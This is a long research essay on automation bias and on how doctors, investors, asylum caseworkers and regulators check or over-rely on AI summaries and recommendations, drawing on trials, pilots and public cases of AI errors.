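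Doctors don't always follow AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases. Those with access had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access, so the doctors with access gained little of its advantage.

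Together, the two trials suggest that doctors have trouble telling when to follow the model, not simply that they trust it too much. But the trials differ in ways that could explain their contrasting results. Qazi and colleagues gave doctors a recommendation for each case, which is more like receiving a finished report than having a tool to question. Their doctors also had AI training, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that trained doctors benefit more from AI. The training evidently did not stop them from following wrong advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it is unknown whether they would have done worse. Experience doesn't remove the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which wrong suggestions about mammograms misled even very experienced radiologists.

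The same researchers then tried to help doctors notice the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), they ran a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and again put errors into three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged across three language models from different families. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

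The trial can't show which cue helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because it marked the cases that needed a second look, while the benchmark figure was the same for all six. But the light can only flag errors that the rating models detect. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges rarely detect a missing fact, so "safe in adults" might well get a green light despite what it leaves out.

### Doctors who checked drafted replies

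Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on messages to patients mentioned earlier. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies and edited them where they saw a need. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
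- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed the errors in about two thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the error involving the child.

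For each flawed draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent it without changing a word. At least 13 missed the error, so at least four edited the draft and still left the error in. These doctors must have read some of the draft, but they missed the part that mattered, like the official who opens the trial and looks at the wrong table. Counting only untouched drafts would have overlooked them.

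These were nearly ideal conditions for checking. The drafts were replies to common inquiries, the doctors knew the subject, and each draft came with the patient's own message. Checking took little effort and missing a blood clot could be fatal, so under the reading rule, they should have checked every draft. Yet d, the chance of finding the error, was only about a third. In the worked example it was 60%, even though the reader had to get through a full report.

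The doctors didn't notice a problem. Afterwards, 95% said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. A health service that surveyed its doctors about such a tool would get mostly positive answers.

The simulation had no comparison group of doctors writing replies without AI, so some of the doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. They also knew that no real patient would read their replies. Doctors in real clinics have been less receptive to AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots they used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they did use.

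### Investors with a summary of a 200-page report

*Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (Wong, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tests something closer to a layered report in a field experiment. Listed companies in China publish annual reports averaging about 200 pages, and most then hold an online meeting where anyone who registers can type questions for the managers. Most of the audience are private investors.

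In April and May 2024, the researchers placed a link labelled "Annual Report Highlights" on the meeting pages of 762 randomly chosen companies. The link opened a five-bullet AI summary of the company's annual report. For about half of these companies, each bullet was also marked positive, negative or neutral. Another 343 companies had no link.

Companies with a summary received an average of 19.86 questions, 39% more than the 14.27 received by those without one. Wong and colleagues put the increase at 46%, presumably after adjusting for differences between companies. These figures come from an October 2024 draft marked as preliminary and may change in later versions.

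Investors' questions also moved towards the topics in the summary. For companies without a link, the researchers generated summaries but hid them, to see how often investors raised the same topics unprompted. Half of the questions matched the hidden summaries, compared with 57% for the summaries investors could open.

Combining these averages gives a rough idea of what the summary added.

| Questions per meeting, roughly | No summary | Summary |
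|---|---|---|
| On the summary's topics | 7.1 | 11.3 |
| On other topics | 7.1 | 8.5 |

Three quarters of the extra questions were about something in the summary, but the number of questions on other topics didn't fall. The summary increased attention to the topics it covered without visibly reducing attention to others.

On average, the link received 23 clicks per meeting, equal to about a tenth of the number of participants. If those clicks produced all of the 5.6 extra questions, about one in four led to a question. That seems high for people typing questions to a company's managers. Some of the effect may have been indirect, since everyone could see the questions and answers, which could have encouraged others to ask their own.

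Inexperienced investors followed the summary most closely. Those who had asked no questions in the previous year were more likely to ask about the summary's topics, whereas those who had been active asked slightly more questions than before and turned to topics it left out. Readers of the monitor report could split the same way. An administrator might ask about the complication rate after seeing it on page 1, while a cardiologist might notice that page 1 omits older patients and ask about them.

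Investors also picked up negative points more than positive ones, much as negative summaries influenced the shoppers more. Readers may therefore ask fewer questions about a reassuring line such as "safe in adults" than about a worrying one.

Google's AI overviews reduced how often people went on to other websites, but these summaries led investors to ask for more, probably largely because of the setting. The investors were at a meeting about the company, managers were there to answer, and asking took only a sentence. When there was a summary, managers also gave answers that were 35 words longer on average and included more figures and supporting evidence. An official who could ask the trial's investigators questions might use page 1 in the same way.

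The investors who asked questions may not have checked the summary, however. The researchers counted clicks on the summary but didn't count how many investors opened the annual report. They planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have caught one. Trading in the companies with summaries increased, but that doesn't show that the investors traded well.

### Investors with nothing else to read

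In *Decision-oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured whether investors made the right decisions. They collected transcripts of financial news broadcasts over 30 days and had GPT-4o write its own versions of two kinds of report, a morning brief that summarizes the previous day's trading and the overnight news, and a closing report that analyses the day and looks ahead to the next. Each day's coverage drew on about 2,400 news articles, too many to give the model at once, so they first narrowed down the companies using either market data, such as trading volume, or the list of companies the journalists had mentioned.

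Three experienced investors then used each text to pick stocks they felt confident would rise or fall within hours. They could earn bonuses for doing well and could not consult any other sources.

| Correct predictions, average of the three investors | Journalists' text | AI text, companies chosen by market data | AI text, companies the journalists mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning brief | 37% | 46% | 46% |
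| Closing report | 47% | 58% | 55% |

All three investors did better with the AI morning briefs than with the journalists' text, but they still got fewer than half of their predictions right. Huang, Wang and Chen conclude that neither people nor AI models consistently beat chance when they had only summaries. One investor's score of 75% raised the overall result for closing reports to 58%. The other two did no better on average with those reports than with the journalists' text.

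Three people are too few to support a strong conclusion. The comparison also put the journalists at a disadvantage, because their text was a transcript of live television, which mentions many companies without making clear which way each is heading. The result may show only that a short, focused text is easier to act on than a long, unfocused one.

The investors also sold less after reading AI briefs. Sales made up about 34% of their trades with the journalists' morning briefs, but 27% with AI briefs about the same companies and 21% with AI briefs about companies chosen using market data. Huang, Wang and Chen suggest that the AI briefs may have favoured good news over bad. They also cite Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), who found that reports written by GPT-4 swayed investors' choices, especially among novices.

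Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now word their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down what executives would prefer not to highlight. For readers of AI summaries of these filings, q is highest for the facts that would change their minds. This could affect many investors. In a May 2026 survey of 100 institutional investors, described in *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (2026), 16% used AI all the time to analyse transcripts of earnings calls, and 45% used it often. A manufacturer of heart monitors could do the same in a trial report, for instance by giving the patients' ages only in a table that a model is unlikely to open.

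Wong and colleagues still mention one reason to prefer an AI summary. A 2019 study by Cardinaels and colleagues found that automatic summaries made investors value companies more cautiously than summaries by the companies' own managers did. Managers have a motive to slant what they write, as do researchers who write abstracts.

### From advice to summaries

The doctors already had the information to catch many of the errors. For example, a doctor who read the child's symptoms carefully could have seen that the draft was wrong. The official can't tell from page 1 that the age limit is missing, so readers of summaries will probably miss more errors than the doctors did.

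Participants in these experiments also met many errors, which gave them more chances to grow suspicious than an official whose tool misleads her once in twenty reports. Half of the recommendations were flawed in the trials by Qazi and colleagues, as were four of the 18 drafts in the message simulation. Biro and colleagues suspected that even 14 sound drafts had made their doctors less vigilant.

The official could be more careful than the doctors. She starts with no view of the monitor and may read further because she needs to understand it. A doctor who has read a case may already lean towards a diagnosis, and a plausible recommendation can be enough for the doctor to decide.

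The age of the models matters less here than in studies of how often AI makes mistakes. ChatGPT-4o is long out of date, but Qazi and colleagues wrote the errors into its advice themselves, and a doctor's reaction to a planted error doesn't depend on how often the model would have made it. Newer models may still change how people react to errors, if people come to expect fewer of them.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial at real clinics, provides some evidence that professionals don't simply adopt what an AI gives them. Software could not distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had first used the chatbot from those of other doctors, and examination, diagnosis and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. But if the chatbot was usually right, doctors who relied on it would have written much the same notes as doctors who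 worked alone. Their notes would differ mainly in cases where the chatbot was wrong, and the trial included no planted errors that would reveal such differences.

### The missing experiment

The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies recorded how far an official, an insurance underwriter or a medical reviewer read into a long AI report whose summary conflicted with its body. Such an experiment may exist, but without it, the answer to the central question can only be inferred from studies that each lack some part of the situation.

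| Study | Long document under the AI text | Known error | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | No | Yes | Use of the advice, quality of the diagnosis |
| Biro and colleagues | No | Yes | Edits to each draft |
| Wong and colleagues | Yes, about 200 pages | No | Clicks on the summary, questions asked |
| Huang, Wang and Chen | Yes, but out of reach | No | Trades and their accuracy |

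An experiment similar in form used a report and summary written by people. US regulators require a two-page summary from any company whose annual report has more than 15 pages on risks. The American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* describes a test of such a summary, in which 100 private investors worked with a modified annual report. Adding the summary did not change their judgments. However, the experiment was meant to help investors use the risk disclosures, not to test whether they would notice a summary that contradicted the disclosures.

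The heart monitor report could be used to run the missing test. One group of officials would get the 60 pages with an accurate summary, "safe in adults under 65". A second group would get the same pages, but with "under 65" missing from the summary on page 1, and a third would get no summary. The software would log which pages each official opened and for how long. Comparing the first two groups would show how many wrong approvals the omission caused. The third group would show how well people do without the AI summary, which the trial by Qazi and colleagues did not measure.

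The experiment would also have to vary the stakes, for example by having half of each group decide for the sports clinic and half for the geriatric ward. If officials read equally little in both cases, the experiment would have shown over-reliance, not just reliance.

Such experiments may be hard to find partly because they need many participants and a lot of their time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct decisions from 50% to 30%, researchers need about 90 people in each group. Testing three versions of the report at two levels of stakes takes six groups, or about 540 officials, each of whom would have to set aside an hour or more. Qazi and colleagues could use just 44 doctors partly because each judged six cases. Officials could judge several reports too, but anyone who found the missing age limit in the first would read the next with more suspicion than usual.

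## Field evidence from regulators and public authorities

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has run a trial that resembles the missing experiment but left out the part that could have detected over-reliance. An official interviews each claimant, and the transcript can fill 50 pages or more. An AI tool called Asylum Case Summarisation condenses it into a short summary for the caseworker who decides the claim. A wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution, so the stakes are higher than in any of the experiments above.

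### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week phases in 2024. In May and June, 60 caseworkers had an AI tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, the numbers were 45 and 15. The evaluation doesn't name the model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies it as GPT-4o. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), WIRED identified it as the older GPT-4.

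Caseworkers with the tool took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts, which implies about 72 minutes per case without the tool and 49 with it. The caseworkers logged their own cases, and the Home Office chose the two participating units because they were available, so the saving might differ elsewhere.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew 9% for being inaccurate or missing information.

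The summaries contained no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some told interviewers that they saved very little time as a result. These caseworkers had presumably checked the summaries against the transcript. If so, much of the average time saving may have come from colleagues who did not check.

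A more innocent explanation is that caseworkers who interviewed the claimant themselves may need the summary only as a reminder. In a July 2025 survey of 252 caseworkers, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), 73% said that their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same official apparently conducts the interview and decides the claim. But Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, also found that caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months, and anyone who takes over a departed colleague's case has only the papers.

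### Why "no effect on decisions" is weak evidence

The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. Reviewers had examined a "dip-sample" of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. They attributed none of the failures to the tool.

The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, but the pilot was too small to detect a moderate effect in any case. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Even if reviewers had examined all 429, the difference in pass rates between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. With 50 decisions from each group, it would have been about 20 points. Both figures assume that 54% of decisions normally pass review, which is the share Tuckett's inspectors found satisfactory in the year to October 2025. If one summary in ten were badly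 flawed and half of those led to a bad decision, the pass rate would fall by only five points.

The measure is also doubtful. The reviewers used Calibre, the Home Office's system for recording quality checks. Tuckett calculated the 54% from Calibre records, but the Home Office's own analysis for the same period gave 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

The most serious problem, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed, was that the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be wrong. Over-reliance causes harm when a summary is wrong. The pilot was like correcting "safe in adults" on page 1 of the heart monitor report before the health official saw it, then observing that she made a good decision. It could still have detected harm from errors the specialists missed, but nobody knows how many there were.

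The evaluators assessed over-reliance by interviewing 11 users after the second phase. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. The interviewees also thought it couldn't, because it didn't replace any stage of the process. Their reasoning relies on how the process is supposed to work. The shopping experiment also gave reason to distrust such self-reports.

Critics have also relied on weak figures. Many have repeated the statistic that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase, and the evaluators discarded the second survey because only six people replied. If the 23% comes from the first survey, as seems likely, it represents six people. Byline Times (2025) repeats a more worrying claim from the news site Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information.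 The published evaluation doesn't include that figure.

Outsiders may not be able to settle these questions soon. In June 2026, the UK's information regulator ruled that the Home Office could withhold information requested about the evaluation of its asylum tools (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). However, the Home Office described the pilots as small in its evaluation and recommended a full evaluation after deployment. A minister also told Parliament that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had reviewed and agreed the methods (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

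### The tool in everyday use

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister Alex Norris answered a question about how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers. He said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

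Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers don't have to verify the tool's output against the source. A caseworker can read the summary and then the whole transcript without comparing the two. If the summary says the claimant fled because of a family dispute, the caseworker may read the transcript with that in mind and treat a passing mention of a political meeting on page 31 as background.

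Later monitoring data come from replies to freedom of information requests. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries, passing 139 and failing 45. The published figures do not account for the other 19. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

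| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All of them, before use | 203 |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for getting oriented in the case, or a low score for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% at the second |

The live rate looks worse, but the two checks used different standards, and the live one is more lenient about omissions. Specialists score each summary on whether it left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low score on this point alone can't make a summary fail. A summary could omit a claimant's account of torture and still pass if the rest was consistent and seemed useful.

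EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the organisation's estimate that the 203 checks covered about 0.3% of some 70,000 cases. A random sample of 203 is enough to estimate a failure rate to within about six percentage points, whether there are 7,000 summaries or 70,000, so the small percentage isn't a flaw in itself. It is unclear whether this sample was random, and even a random sample wouldn't catch errors in the summaries of claimants outside it. In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary before it reached the caseworker, but now the caseworker has to catch the errors.

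Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced in that time. If it was only 10,000 and the 15% failure rate held, about 1,500 were faulty. In that case, caseworkers either rarely noticed the faults or noticed them and didn't report them. The low number of reports doesn't show which, and it isn't evidence that the summaries are sound.

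Caseworkers also have little time for checking. In Tuckett's survey, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work over its quality. National figures don't show the promised gain in speed. According to EIN, Open Rights Group calculated that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% below the same period in 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Many things besides the tool could explain this, including staffing and the mix of cases.

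The borders inspectorate may investigate. Bot Mutiny relays WIRED's report that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for next year. The Home Office told WIRED that it would publish updated evaluations.

### The duty to consider the evidence

In ordinary life, someone who stops at a summary takes a risk. An official who does so may also break the law. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers, sets out the argument for asylum claims:

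1. The person who decides a claim must take all obviously relevant material into account, including the claimant's testimony.
2. That person has to consider it. It isn't enough that an AI tool processed it.
3. If a caseworker relies on a summary instead of fully examining the transcript, and the summary has left out something relevant, there is a significant risk that the decision ignored evidence it had to address.

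A decision based on an inaccurate summary could also be unlawful because it rests on a material error of fact. But the barristers accept that no such problem arises when a caseworker uses the summary as an aid and properly considers the whole transcript. The legal standard therefore seems close to the reading rule for decisions with very high stakes.

This is a legal opinion commissioned by a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling. To test it in court, a claimant would have to show what the caseworker had read, which the signed decision may not reveal. The barristers recommend software that makes caseworkers view the source material and records each step. Such a log would help claimants and give researchers a record of what people read, which the experiments lack.

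The Home Office says that the tool saves time and that caseworkers still read everything. The barristers also find it hard to see where the saving comes from if a caseworker must read the whole transcript to confirm the summary. I think this goes slightly too far. Caseworkers may have spent some of the original 72 minutes rereading and finding their place, which a good summary can make unnecessary. But the time spent reviewing transcripts fell by a third in the pilot, which is large enough that the Home Office should find out which pages caseworkers stopped reading.

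The claimant is best placed to notice an omission because she knows what she said. She can correct the record of her interview but never sees the summary of it. According to the opinion, fairness entitles claimants to know about the tool and see its output. Illingworth reports that the minister Anna Turley wrote in August 2026 that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell claimants about the tool.

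A refused claimant may get a second reader on appeal. However, Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges are allowed to use Microsoft's Copilot to summarize bundles of evidence, but not for analysis. A summary by a different system may catch what the first one missed, but if both systems tend to drop the same kind of detail, the appeal offers less protection than it appears to.

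### Regulators that tested or adopted AI summaries

In early 2024, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, compared summaries written by its staff with summaries from Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that is now obsolete. The staff and the model each summarized five public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, with instructions to pick out mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation. Reviewers who didn't know AI was involved gave the human summaries 81% of the available marks and the AI summaries 47%.

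In ASIC's exercise, the model often missed the relevant passages and had difficulty giving page references. The reviewers thought that using its summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check them against the submissions, which sometimes made the point better. This concern could also apply to a much better model if its summaries still lacked usable references. ASIC didn't test whether staff would have checked the summaries, and no regulatory decision depended on the exercise.

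In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put an AI assistant called Elsa, built on Anthropic's Claude, straight into daily use. The agency said its uses included summarizing side effects and speeding up reviews of trial protocols. The following month, current and former officials told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. One said that anything a reviewer didn't have time to double-check was unreliable. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, and the agency stressed that using it was voluntary.

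At that point Elsa played a smaller part in approving drugs than the headlines implied. Staff told CNN that it couldn't open many of the company submissions they needed for reviews, and they used it mostly for organizing work and summarizing meetings. In December 2025 the FDA announced that staff could also use AI agents for work including pre-market reviews and review validation, though use remained optional.

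An FDA reviewer reading an AI summary of a company's application would be in nearly the same position as the health official, but with better training and far more pages to check. The CNN interviews show that some reviewers do check, since they found the invented studies, but interviews can't establish how many don't. There appears to be no published record of how often reviewers open the documents behind an Elsa summary.

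### Flawed reports that reached officials

Three public cases involve documents that people wrote with some help from AI. Outsiders found the errors in all three.

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a 237-page report by the consultancy Deloitte on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report had cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that it cited a colleague's book that he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book didn't exist, and other references and a quotation from a court judgment were also false. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and repaid part of its fee.

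Rudge found the problem in the references, the part of a report that decision-makers are least likely to read. He needed to know the colleague's work to spot it, because a false reference looks just like a real one. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations were unchanged. If that is right, officials who acted on the recommendations were not misled about what to do. Rudge objected that nobody should trust recommendations that rest on such foundations. There is no public evidence that the department made a particular decision because of a false reference.

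In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page plan for staffing its health services, which Deloitte had written for nearly C$1.6 million. In November a local news outlet, The Independent, reported that at least four of the plan's citations were false. Its journalists had checked the references and asked researchers about papers attributed to them, and one researcher confirmed that hers did not exist. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively for a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations. The reporting didn't trace any specific staffing decision to the four citations.

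The third document did lead to a decision. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham recommended barring Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match at Aston Villa, after West Midlands Police assessed the match as high risk. The police report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force had not used AI, but in January 2026 he wrote to them that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot.

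The invented match came to light through outside scrutiny of the police report, including by MPs, though it is unclear who first spotted it. Anyone could have exposed it by looking up West Ham's fixtures. The police officers who passed the report on evidently didn't check, and neither did the advisory group before making its recommendation.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The policing inspectorate found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for material to support a ban it already favoured. An officer looking for such material has little reason to question a reported match that supports the ban. The group based its recommendation on the whole police assessment, which also relied heavily on violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, so the supporters might still have been excluded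 if Copilot had made no mistake.

These three cases are probably not representative of what goes wrong, because all of them came to light through fabrications. A consultant's report with an equally serious omission might never make the news.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary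 competence, training and authority.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

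The listed areas include help with examining asylum applications, so a tool like the Home Office's could count as high-risk if an EU country used it. But the Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, unless they profile people. A provider might argue that summarizing a transcript is preparatory, much as the Home Office describes its tool as an aid. The health official's research tool would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because the list doesn't cover general research for approving equipment.

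Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't expressly require anyone to open the material beneath a summary. It requires that people be able to stay aware of the temptation to rely on the summary alone. Awareness may not be enough, since training in AI did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following wrong advice. If a provider met the duty with an on-screen warning, it might change very little. Linking each sentence of the summary to the right passage in the transcript would at least make checking quicker.

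## Field evidence from health services

A hospital patient's record can hold years of notes, and the next doctor may have only a few minutes to read it. Health services now use AI to write summaries at several points in a patient's care. Before a visit, a tool can condense the old notes into a page. During the visit, an AI scribe can turn the conversation into a note. When a patient leaves hospital, another tool can draft the "hospital course", the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay.

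After a patient leaves hospital, the family doctor who takes over may know about the stay only from the discharge summary. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* cites earlier research in which patients with clearer and more complete discharge letters had fewer complications afterwards.

Clinicians who use these tools are more like the health official than most participants in the experiments were. They have a short AI summary above a long document, and a patient may be harmed if the summary is wrong. But they have often met the patient, so they can sometimes notice a mistake without opening the full document.

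### Discharge summaries at Stanford

From August to October 2025, Stanford researchers tested a tool called MedAgentBrief on a hospital unit with 11 doctors. Every night it used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a hospital course for each patient from the doctors' notes. The doctors received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them. They used AI text in the final note for 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

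Each statement in a MedAgentBrief draft linked to the note it came from. The pilot's listed outcomes cover harm, errors, time and burnout, but not how often doctors opened those links. *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* has a control labelled "Show Citations", so doctors may have had to use it to see the links.

The time logs give some indirect evidence that doctors read the drafts. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that doctors believed they saved more than 10 minutes per summary, but the largest saving in the logs was about three minutes, with one doctor's median time falling from 10.7 minutes to 7.8. Two of the seven doctors with usable data became slower. Doctors who pasted in the drafts unread would probably have finished much sooner. But the logs don't separate checking from rewording, and they may not include time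 spent reading the email.

The researchers think revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one. If so, a doctor's own estimate of the time she saved is weak evidence of how much she checked the draft.

The doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported missing information in 25, factual mistakes in 20 and invented content in two. They rated 88 drafts as harmless and one as likely to cause moderate harm. That draft recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk.

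These error counts include only what the doctors noticed. The doctors also commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use, so the worst drafts may be underrepresented.

Some of the missing facts were not in any note the tool had read. They concerned events after the overnight draft, or laboratory results stored elsewhere in the record. A doctor could have checked every statement in such a draft against its linked source, found that they all matched, and still not have learned what was missing.

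The small pilot seems to have had real benefits. Average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1.33 is the usual cutoff for clinically significant burnout. But only ten doctors answered the survey both before and after the pilot. There was also no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

The drafts also included facts that doctors had not known. One mentioned a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the hospital stay but was important for the family doctor. April Liang, a Stanford physician and one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. A doctor is also least likely to notice an omission in these patients' drafts, because she has few memories of her own to compare them with.

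According to epocrates, the researchers warn that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients. Doctors would then have less time to check the drafts. Stanford turned off MedAgentBrief in April 2026 to make way for a similar tool from its record-system supplier, and the new tool may perform differently.

### Tools that answer questions about a record

Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system, answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. Each claim in its answers has a citation, and for claims drawn from notes, a card shows the relevant passage. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues gave 20 clinical staff ten tasks each, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. The staff, who did not know the patients, did five tasks with Scout and five with the record alone. Senior doctors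 scored the work from 0 to 10 without knowing whether Scout had been used.

Tasks took about 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it. Work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.24. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher, a difference that chance could explain.

This is good evidence that clinicians can work faster from AI summaries without doing worse work, but weaker evidence that they check the summaries. The researchers had told participants to verify their work, and Scout made few errors for them to find. The researchers reviewed a sample of 187 claims and found only six that lacked proper support, two of which were true but poorly cited. A participant who checked nothing might have scored almost as well. The main results don't include how often participants opened the cards.

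Checking the cited source would not have caught some of the errors. Scout sometimes reported a finding from an old note that a newer note contradicted. In those cases the cited note supported the claim, so a reader would find the mistake only by looking for a newer one.

Participants rated their own performance slightly lower when they used Scout, although the scorers did not. Gao and colleagues suggest that searching a record by hand makes people familiar with it and so more confident. The doctors who reviewed drafted replies to patients trusted the AI too much, so clinicians can evidently trust these tools too little or too much.

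Stanford's LLM tool, ChatEHR, is built into the hospital's record system. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 staff completed training on the tool and that users held 23,000 sessions in the first three months after its wide release in September 2025. About 30% of queries asked for a summary. Software compared 719 of these summaries with the records and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary.

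That average may be too high. Duke used a similar automated check, and when researchers reviewed 17 claims it had flagged, they found that 11 were supported. With the same share of false alarms, Stanford's average would be about 0.8 per summary, though 17 claims are too few for a reliable estimate. The check also covers only what a summary states, so it can't count omissions.

ChatEHR's training video told users to verify answers before basing decisions on them. The monitoring Shah and colleagues describe covers response times, tasks, errors and user ratings, but not whether users then opened the notes. About three quarters of sessions consisted of a single question. Those users may have accepted the first answer or turned to the notes, which were in the same system. Some users who knew consumer chatbots expected citations, which suggests that ChatEHR didn't provide them. If so, doctors had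 to search for the source of a doubtful sentence themselves, as the Home Office's caseworkers did.

Shah and colleagues value the time saved at about $2.2 million a year, assuming each query saves ten minutes of searching. The discharge pilot is a reason to doubt that assumption, since doctors there also believed they saved ten minutes. At three minutes a query, the figure would be about $660,000. Time spent checking answers would reduce it further.

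A tool that reads the whole record can still find what a hurried person would miss. In one case, almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to identify the type of cancer in a patient's lymph node. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another institution in the patient's record, which led specialists to a definite answer. This is one user's account, but a correct cancer diagnosis can matter more than saving many minutes.

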